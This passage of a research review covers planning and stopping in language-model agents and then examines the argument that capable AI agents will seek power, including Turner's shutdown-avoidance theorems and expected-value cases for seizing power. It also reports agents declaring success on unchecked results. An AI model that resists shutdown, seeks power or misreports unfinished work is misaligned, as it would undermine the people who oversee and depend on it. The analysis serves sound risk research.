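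When Russell and Wefald's ideal agent thinks further, it keeps its current action unless it finds a better one. The agents in this study, however, could lose a good plan by thinking again, because whatever they wrote replaced the old plan, which disappeared from the record.

The researchers tested this in two games. In Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft, the agent has to find food, make tools and fend off monsters, and it earns rewards for 22 achievements. In the other game, it looks for a path through a network of points but sees only the connections near it. Neither game advances while the agent thinks, so there is no penalty for delay.

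The agent was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, used without special training. It played each game 100 times at each planning frequency: never, every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on. Results in both games were best at intermediate frequencies. In Crafter, the average reward was 0.343 without plans, 0.379 with a plan every four steps and 0.349 with a plan at every step. Planning at every step barely improved on never planning, but used about 69 times as many tokens.

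In the path-finding game, the agent that planned at every step went straight back to the point it had just left more often than any other agent. The agent that never planned also turned back often. Agents that planned at only some steps turned back less and reached the target more often. As in Tileworld, sticking to a plan for a while helped, even though replanning took no time in the path-finding game.

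How often it was best to plan depended on the model and the task. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, did much worse in Crafter the more it planned, probably because its plans were poor. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the path-finding game with no plan or a single plan at the start, perhaps because the game was easy for it.

Paglieri and colleagues tried the simpler approach of letting models decide when to plan. When told to plan only when necessary, the models often planned at every step or not at all.

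### Training an agent to choose when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues then trained the smaller model in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate 1,024 games of Crafter played by the 70B model, which had planned at regular intervals of 2 to 12 steps, varying from game to game. The researchers used 16 different instructions for writing plans, so the smaller model saw many kinds of plans. In the second stage, it played the game itself, and reinforcement learning strengthened the behavior that led to higher rewards. For comparison, they trained other versions with only one stage, or without plans.

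| Model | Training | When it plans | Average reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | None for this game | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B | None for this game | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B | None for this game | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B | Imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B | Imitation only | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B | Reinforcement only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
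| 8B | Reinforcement only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B | Both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B | Both stages | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

After both stages of training, the small model that could plan earned a reward of 0.387 in Crafter, slightly more than the best result of a model almost nine times its size, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. However, the large model had no training in Crafter. The comparison with the small model that never planned, which earned 0.298, is more informative because the two small models had learned from the same games and both had reinforcement learning.

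With reinforcement learning alone, without the first stage, the model that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't, and wrote more than 10,000 tokens. It apparently needed examples of useful plans before it could learn when to plan.

The researchers at first subtracted points for planning too often, but the agents then tended to stop planning altogether. After the researchers removed the penalty, the agents still came to plan less often and more briefly as they improved. So these agents learned to save tokens without a penalty, because frequent planning didn't help them in the game.

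In a separate test, Paglieri and colleagues deducted 0.001 or 0.005 from the reward for each token of planning. The agents wrote fewer and shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that, after enough training, the agents did much of their planning internally. The researchers didn't examine the agents' activations, so the agents may instead have learned habits that work well in Crafter.

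They also had GPT-5 mini, another language model, assess how the agents used their plans. By its assessment, the fully trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as a monster appearing. After imitation alone, the figures were 16% and 35%. The remaining 39% of the fully trained agent's plans include some it abandoned for no good reason and others that took longer than 15 steps. The agent had learned something about when to replan, but its replanning was still far from perfect.

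No agent collected diamonds in Crafter on its own. The trained agent got the diamond after about 20 attempts when a person wrote the plan for it: look for iron, place a crafting table and a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and then mine. It could carry out these steps but didn't put them together by itself. In one game, the agent failed despite a sound plan to craft an item, because it hadn't checked that it had access to a furnace.

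### Thinking instead of looking

In Crafter, the danger was changing plans too often. An agent can also reason about its surroundings when it should be looking at them. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this in 19 models that were asked to fix real software bugs. The models could read files, edit them and run tests. Cuadron and colleagues define "overthinking" as relying on internal reasoning and neglecting the feedback from such actions, regardless of how much the model writes.

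Some language-model agents kept making elaborate plans but hardly carried them out. Others issued a series of commands at once, each of which assumed that the previous one had worked. Still others gave up or declared success based on a result they had predicted but not checked.

A language model scored about 4,000 attempts from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without information about which had succeeded. Its scores agreed well with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 attempts. Models trained to reason averaged 3.5, and other models averaged 2.2. Each additional point was associated with a drop in the share of faults fixed of about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and about 16 for the others.

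These correlations don't prove that overthinking caused the failures. An agent may fall back on its own reasoning because its commands keep failing, as Cuadron and colleagues suspect of the smaller models. Consistent with this, when o1 could use a built-in format for giving commands to tools, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Its earlier overthinking may therefore have been partly due to difficulty in acting, rather than poor judgement about how much to think. However, the same format helped o1 much less on another test, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

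o1's average overthinking score was lower at high reasoning effort (2.4) than at low effort (2.8). High effort also fixed more of the faults, 29.1% compared with 21.0%, but the run cost $1,400 instead of $400. Low effort therefore cost $19 per percentage point of faults fixed, and each additional point from high effort cost $123.

Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 two or three times at low effort and, for each fault, kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score. Two attempts fixed 27.3% of the faults for $800. Three attempts fixed 30.3% for $1,200, slightly more than at high effort and for less money.

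*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared thinking and looking more directly. The agent used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to carry out tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. A typical task needs about six steps, and the agent could take up to 30. Reasoning briefly before each action, rather than writing only actions, raised its success rate on 62 test tasks from 14.8% to 23.8%.

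The researchers then tried three ways of using more tokens. In the first, they told the agent to think again, up to four times, before each action. In the second, they had it draft three, five or seven actions at each step and take the most common. In the third, they asked it to check again after it declared the task finished, and let it keep using the website. The third method raised the success rate to at least 28%. With the same number of tokens, the other two raised it by less than 3 percentage points.

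When the agent had to think again before acting, it changed its action only 15% of the time, and most of those changes only put the same steps in a different order. When it checked again at the end, it changed its mind about 25% of the time. In one case, it had found the right address in an address book and stopped, then noticed that the task was to change the address. More reasoning can't supply a fact on a page the agent hasn't opened, and too many repeated checks confused the agent and led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

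Shen and colleagues also trained agents to explore. Agents that could take only a few steps in training learned to stop too early. Those that could take many from the start often wandered, because they had learned to treat random clicks as part of success. The best method raised the limit from 10 steps to 30 during training. The resulting agent succeeded in 64.8% of 427 tasks on real websites, compared with 59.1% for a fixed limit of 10, 45.2% for a fixed limit of 30, and 55.8% for the untrained model. As the agent took more steps over the course of training, it wrote less reasoning at each one.

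It still sometimes stopped at the wrong moment. When asked for a software project from 2022, it found one from 2021, wrote that this didn't meet the criteria and submitted it anyway. Searching further would have helped, as would acting on its own note that the project didn't qualify.

Exploring works well on the web partly because an agent can usually go back. An agent that sends payments or deletes files can't safely try an action to see what happens, so it has more reason to plan first.

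### Where long tasks go wrong

Longer tasks are harder to plan, but they also give an agent more chances to make ordinary mistakes. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects. For their tests on websites and operating systems, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time, then joined several together or added steps in the middle. If an agent failed a longer version, it was probably not because it couldn't do the original task.

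The models tested were GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. As tasks grew, success held up or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions to website tasks, and after more additions to tasks with databases and operating systems.

The drop was also steep in a simulation where the model had to write a complete plan for two robot arms before they moved. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and then 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 4%. If the longest tasks had consisted of four independent parts, each as easy as the shortest task, GPT-5-mini would have completed about 74%. The parts weren't independent, because an arm that is still holding one cube can't pick up the next, and the models' plans sometimes didn't account for this. Since the models couldn't correct their plans along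 the way, this is the study's clearest evidence of weak planning.

The failures on websites had more varied causes. In one, the agent had to report the cost of a cancelled order. It found the order and read the total, $365.42, but wrote that it would report this after visiting the page for video games. It kept leaving the page that showed the total until it reached the 60-step limit. The agent may have lost track of its task, which is a problem of memory and attention as much as of planning. Wang and colleagues found that planning errors, limited memory and forgotten instructions together accounted for a substantial share of failures. They concluded that stronger models alone probably wouldn't solve the problem.

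Newer models have nevertheless come to handle much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a model's 50% time horizon, which its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A January 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, gave a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR published new measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

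A time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, not by how far ahead a model must plan to do them. A model could translate a large program from one programming language to another one file at a time, running the tests after each. This might take a person a week, but the model would rarely have to think more than a few steps ahead. It would need skill, a record of what it had done and a way to notice mistakes. Another week-long task might depend on a design decision made on the first day, and so require the model to plan much further ahead.

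Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those which take 30, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent gains are in the harder range, above 30 minutes.

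The newest models are strongest where a program can check the result. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks of this kind. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covered work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Grading arguments needs little planning, so poor planning can't be their only weakness.

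Long office projects show a similar gap. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes 91 tasks based on projects lasting several weeks. The model has to find what it needs among thousands of emails, messages and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, met every requirement in only 3% of tasks. A single missed detail counts as failure, and the result doesn't show whether failures came from bad plans or missed details.

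### Do agents stop at the right time?

The newest models seem to waste less effort. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on a test of using ordinary computer programs and took about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Faster computing could explain some of the time saved. ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models in unfamiliar games, gives better evidence because it counts actions. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. So Astra has largely overcome the aimless exploring of earlier agents, at least in these games, though the number of actions doesn't show how much it thought between them.

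It is harder to tell whether models stop at the right time on open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% on tasks that included planning research projects. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for employees. These grades don't show whether the models stopped too soon or couldn't have done better with more time.

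A model may stop too soon because it overrates its first draft and so underestimates how much a second would improve on it. This can happen even if its stopping rule is sensible. In that case, a better judge of the draft would help more than a higher effort setting.

Some designers have a second agent judge the first agent's work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a test in which the second agent reviews each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it. The share of jobs finished to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. The models also improved over that time, so we can't tell from the increase how much the reviewer contributes.

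None of these studies compares an agent's stopping point with the best possible one, as the Princeton and Berkeley experiments did for people who clicked through a web of hidden points. For most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best stopping point. It depends partly on how much the user cares about the result, and an agent often doesn't know whether it is drafting a contract or a note to a colleague. The models of 2024 and 2025 stopped too early in some cases and too late in others, and prompts and effort settings didn't reliably correct this. Paglieri and colleagues' training worked much better, but only in a single game. Current models probably come closest to stopping at the right time when they can use a test or a score to check whether their work is good enough, and do worse when they have to judge that for themselves.

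## The argument that capable agents will seek power

The worry about agents that can carry out long tasks on their own is older than language models. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) worked out step by step how this tendency might lead to catastrophe.

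Carlsmith's argument has six steps and covers the years up to 2070. The first is that it will become possible to build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous, and the second is that people will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some systems will then seek power and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

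The part of this reasoning about the agents themselves, which this report calls the power argument, needs five premises. The numbering is a reconstruction, since none of Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith sets out the argument this way.

1. Power would help with most goals.
2. The agent's goals reach far enough into the future for power to pay off.
3. The agent finds the plans in which power helps.
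4. It chooses such plans, and nothing it values outweighs them.
5. The power it seeks is enough to disempower people.

All five have to be true of the same agent. An agent that fails any of them could still do harm, but not for the reason the argument gives.

### Premise 1: power would help with most goals

Bostrom lists five things that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A robot can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, and a system with the goal of making paperclips would make fewer if someone changed that goal. Bostrom combines this thesis, called instrumental convergence, with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. If both are true, people can predict some of the means a very intelligent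 system would seek, even though they can't rely on its goal being harmless.

OpenAI produced a small example of power-seeking when it trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders scored only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use the ramps to climb over walls. Carlsmith notes that it's unclear how much these agents planned.

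A game like this can't show what would help with *most* goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) made the claim about most goals precise for Markov decision processes.

Their main example is a robot standing in a hall. It can switch itself off for good, or go through a one-way door into a room on the left or right. Each room has two spots. In the right-hand room, the robot can stay at either spot or walk between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay at only one of the spots and has to leave the other as soon as it gets there. Nobody knows what the robot's goal will be, so they model the reward for being in each place as a random number between 0 and 1.

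Turner and colleagues write their formal measure of power in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, E_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is a state, $R$ is a reward function that gives the reward for each state, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the probability distribution that $R$ is drawn from. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would get from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. POWER is how well an optimal agent could do from a state, averaged over the goals it might have.

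Once the robot has switched itself off, it stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single random number. At a spot in the right-hand room, it can choose the better of two spots and stay there, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. In the left-hand room, at the spot where it can stay, its POWER is $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. This is lower than in the right-hand room because the robot can be at the other spot only every second step, even if that spot is better.

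These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If only being switched off were rewarded, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of shuffling a distribution's rewards among the states. They write $A \geq_{\text{most}} B$ if, for every starting distribution, at least as many of the shuffled versions make $A$ larger than $B$ as make $B$ larger than $A$.

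Suppose the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run. It can spend the rest of its time in five places: the off state and the two spots in each room. If two of these places carry a reward of 1 and the others 0, there are ten possible arrangements. The right-hand room is better than the left-hand room in five of them, worse in three and equally good in two. The right-hand room is better than switching off in five, worse in two and equally good in three.

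For the theorems, $F(s)$ stands for everything the agent can do from $s$. It contains one record for each policy, showing how much time (discounted) the agent would spend in each state. $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$ if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every record in $F(s')$ into a record in $F(s)$. By the first theorem, states with more options tend to have more POWER. If $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$, then for every $\gamma$

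$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \geq_{\text{most}} \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)$$

By the second, keeping options open tends to be optimal. Let $P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$ be the probability that action $a$ is optimal in state $s$. Suppose that the records that begin with $a$ contain a copy of those that begin with $a'$, and that the agent can reach the states concerned only by taking one of these actions. Then

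$$P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma) \geq_{\text{most}} P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma)$$

Every option in the left-hand room has a counterpart in the right-hand room, so going right tends to be optimal for the robot. A related theorem shows that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because the off state is only one of many states where they could end up. In Pac-Man, for instance, it is better under most reward functions to turn away from a ghost that would end the game, although most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

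Even an optimal agent doesn't always go where it would have more POWER. In another example from the same paper, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to one with 2/3. But north is a detour for most goals, and north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions.

### Does counting goals predict anything?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tests the theorems by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of both rooms, so by the second theorem most goals favour going there. With 100 states in Dreamland and random rewards, a robot that cares about its long-run average reward would go there about 97% of the time.

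If that were a good prediction, designers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would value all the ways of counting sheep about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. That would also weaken the conclusion about shutdown, which relies on the agent having many states in which it is running and only one in which it is off. The mathematics still holds under this objection, but the result depends heavily on how someone divides the world into states.

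Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their goals. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI system's training may make some goals far more likely than others.

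Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They write that, under their conditions, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only if we have no other information, and that designers do try to specify good rewards. But they reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Counting reward functions can't establish how hard that is.

### What survives of the first premise

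In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to defend what is true in premise 1 without assuming a Markov decision process. He models an agent that faces a finite series of choices and chance events ending in one of at least three outcomes. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. He makes the agent's utilities random to represent ignorance about its goals. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

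If one position offers every gamble that another offers, and some more, this random agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as the more powerful position, because a destroyed agent has only one gamble left, which a surviving agent could perhaps also get by doing nothing. Free information also makes a position more powerful, since the agent can always ignore it. This result is close to a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1966.

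Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. A veto lets the agent exclude one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the veto and about 0.92 from the boost. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 gets about 0.11 from the veto and 0.25 from the boost. Unless we know which kind of agent it is, we can't tell whether it would choose the veto or the boost.

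The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent, and a position close to it is nearly as good. So premise 1 is strongest for an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power.

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with random desires, and asks which choices she would be more likely to make than if she chose at random. He finds that she would tend to leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, and prefer having more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. She may not always prefer more choices either, because acts that keep options open also leave more to chance. Gallow admits that he doesn't know which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision.

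Gallow and Tarsney seem to disagree about survival partly because they make different assumptions about doing nothing. An agent that cares only about events in the outside world may lose nothing by surviving, because it could then do nothing, which would be just as good as not existing. But if the agent also has desires about its own existence, these are different outcomes, and it might prefer not to exist.

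Philosophers also dispute the claim that an agent will prefer to keep its desires. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal.

### Premise 2: the goals reach far enough

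Gaining power takes time. Suppose an AI system could spend two days gaining control of extra computers, which would then let it work twice as fast. On a three-day task, this would be a mistake, since the system would need three and a half days in all. On a thirty-day task, it would save thirteen days. The system saves time only if the task would otherwise take more than four days. Gallow gives the example of Sia wanting only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If she stopped to gather resources or improve her own mind, you would just wait longer for the milk.

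If $\gamma$ is 0, the robot in the hall cares only about the next place it enters, so with random rewards it is equally likely to go left, go right or switch itself off. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, the probabilities are about 29%, 47% and 24%. The tendency to avoid shutdown therefore comes from caring about the future.

Carlsmith agrees that short-term goals would make AI systems safer, but he doubts that designers can rely on them. People have long-term aims, such as running factories and companies, and will want to automate the work. Training on tasks with many steps may also produce long-term goals by default. And a very capable system might do a lot of harm even in a short time.

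In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile, and he sees no strong commercial case for building systems that care about the unlimited future. But a task like helping a company grow over five years might be long enough. A system could also acquire a longer horizon by accident, for example if it learned to avoid harm and counted harm in the distant future.

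This premise is about how far into the future the agent's goals extend, rather than how much it plans. The worker who pays into a pension fund satisfies it, although she hardly planned.

### Premise 3: the agent finds the plans

An agent can care about the distant future and still never think of using power to influence it. Carlsmith therefore limits his argument to systems with three properties: advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best people at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy.

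A system does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then goes. A thermostat doesn't count, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan because someone asked for one, unless it uses such plans to choose its own actions. A system qualifies if it comes close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour on that basis, even if it doesn't maximise expected utility or plan all the time. Several programs can also form a planner together, for example if one proposes strategies for a company, another predicts their profits and a third divides the chosen strategy into tasks.

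A system has strategic awareness if the model it plans with is broad and accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could predict what would happen if people tried to turn it off about as well as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. A language model might contain a lot of information about power without using it to plan.

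Even together, the two properties don't guarantee premise 3. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly aims to supply only one of two towns. It might plan well towards that goal but never consider plans to seize power, perhaps because training discouraged them. He thinks this would be hard to arrange, because the system would have to understand that power would help it and consistently ignore that fact. But he doesn't rule it out, and he lists this part of the argument among those where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

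The later essay makes the requirements more explicit. The system's behaviour has to come from its planning, it has to carry out its plans, and its search has to include at least one plan for gaining power in ways its designers didn't intend. Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to meet most of these requirements, because a good automated employee needs to plan and follow through.

### Premise 4: nothing outweighs them

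Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with most goals, intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad and Gallow both reject this inference. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow could do more if he were a billionaire, but he doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail.

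Carlsmith replies that the restraint people show in examples like these depends on their circumstances. Most people don't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. For an AI system with superhuman abilities, gaining power might have as few drawbacks as crossing the street. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence is already assuming something about its desires.

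Carlsmith later wrote that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some earlier work. He argues that whether an agent seeks power depends on how its best plan for seizing power compares with its best alternative, so having some reason to seek power isn't enough. That comparison depends on how satisfied the agent is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how likely it is to succeed.

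His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. Keeping her job is worth 50 to her, having the money but living in hiding is worth 100, and failure is worth −100. Her dislike of lying and stealing takes 20 off the value of success. Trying is then worth $0.5 \times 80 - 0.5 \times 100 = -10$, so she keeps her job. If she were sure to succeed, trying would be worth 80, and she would steal the money despite her scruples.

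An AI system that could take over the world easily and in many ways would be like the employee who is sure to succeed. It wouldn't have to fear failure, and if it disliked one method, it could look for another. Tarsney likewise expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what agents will do in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

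Much therefore depends on what AI systems will value. Thorstad points out that a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, meaning its goals aren't the ones people want it to have, but that this doesn't make it dangerous. For premise 4 to hold, a system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care enough about something else to outweigh that concern. Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goal. One simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied situations, and that language models understand morality too well to make them on a catastrophic scale. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone cancer to speed up its search for a cure, it answered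 no and gave sensible reasons.

Carlsmith anticipated this argument. He expects capable systems to understand what people want, because they must in order to be useful, but a system can understand a goal without sharing it. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it would do on a long task with real tools. However, this reply shows only that a system *could* have dangerous values, while premise 4 is that it does.

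### Premise 5: enough power to disempower people

Agents can seek power in moderation. As Thorstad observes, most people want money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An AI system might seek more memory or a larger budget but no further power.

The theorems do little to show that capable agents would try to disempower people. A system that resisted shutdown might aim only to keep running. Thorstad argues that shutdown avoidance would explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies with $\gamma$ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

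One agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, each could get her way only if the others couldn't stop her. How much an AI system's power would threaten people therefore depends on how much its goals conflict with theirs and how willing each side is to defer.

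An agent with a very ambitious goal has more reason to keep seeking power. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, no amount of steel is enough, and the people who use the rest of the steel are in its way. Carlsmith argues that the power many separate systems seek could add up, so no single system has to take over. Whether they would succeed also depends on what people and other AI systems do to stop them.

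### Where the argument assumes unlimited computing

Premises 1, 2 and 5 mainly concern the world and the agent's goals. An extra queen would help a chess player to win whether or not she can work out how to get one. Premise 3 depends on computation. A plan that uses power often begins with steps that bring the goal no closer, such as gaining access to money or machines, so the agent has to search far enough ahead to see what they are for. Premise 4 also depends on computation, because to choose the plan for good reasons, the agent has to estimate how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be and how good the alternatives are. Gallow notes that choosing from more options also takes more deliberation.

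Carlsmith assumes only planning that is good enough to make predictions possible. Turner and colleagues assume much better planning. They define POWER using $V^*_R$, the value of an optimal policy, so it measures what an agent could do if it always found the best policy for its goal. They point out that, by this standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the right ticket.

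In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two regions, each with an astronomical number of possible actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, there are three end states, but only one action leads to the first, one to the second, and all the others to the third. With random rewards, an optimal agent that cares about the long run has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has to learn by trial and error would almost never find the two rare actions. It can expect only 1/2 on the right, so it has more power, in the everyday sense, on the left.

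Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Tarsney and Gallow disagree about how much of premise 1 is true, but both study agents that always choose the option with the highest expected utility, and neither accounts for the computation needed to find that option.

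## How limited planning could weaken the argument

An agent that must spend time or money on computation may never find the plans in which power would help it. This is an objection to premise 3, that the agent finds such plans. It assumes that the agent stops searching when the expected gain from further thought no longer justifies the time or money, and that plans for gaining power are harder to find than ordinary ones.

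The assumption about power is plausible for elaborate plans, because their first steps often don't bring the agent closer to its goal. An AI agent that has to cut a company's delivery costs will soon think of changing the routes, but it would have to work through many more steps to judge a scheme for taking control of the company's budget.

### When a search for power is worth its cost

Suppose the agent has a routine plan worth 0.80 to it. A plan that uses power would be worth 0.95, or 0.15 more, but a search has only a 0.1 chance of finding one. The expected gain from finding a better plan is therefore 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. If searching itself uses up 0.02 of value, the agent would lose 0.005 on average by searching, so it carries out the routine plan. The agent has no aversion to power and would use the better plan if someone gave it one.

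If the search cost a thirteenth as much, about 0.0015, it would gain the agent 0.0135 on average, so the agent would try it. The search would find nothing nine times out of ten, but if each further search had the same chance of success, the agent would keep searching and succeed after ten searches on average, at a total cost of about 0.015. A fall in the cost of thinking could therefore turn an agent that never looks for power into one that nearly always finds a way to get it. However, the agent might give up if repeated failure convinced it that there was nothing to find.

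Whether the agent searches depends as much on the size of the gain as on the cost. If the task were ten times as important to the agent, the same search would be worth 0.15, and the agent would search even at the original cost. Search costs therefore protect most against power-seeking when agents do tasks that matter little to them.

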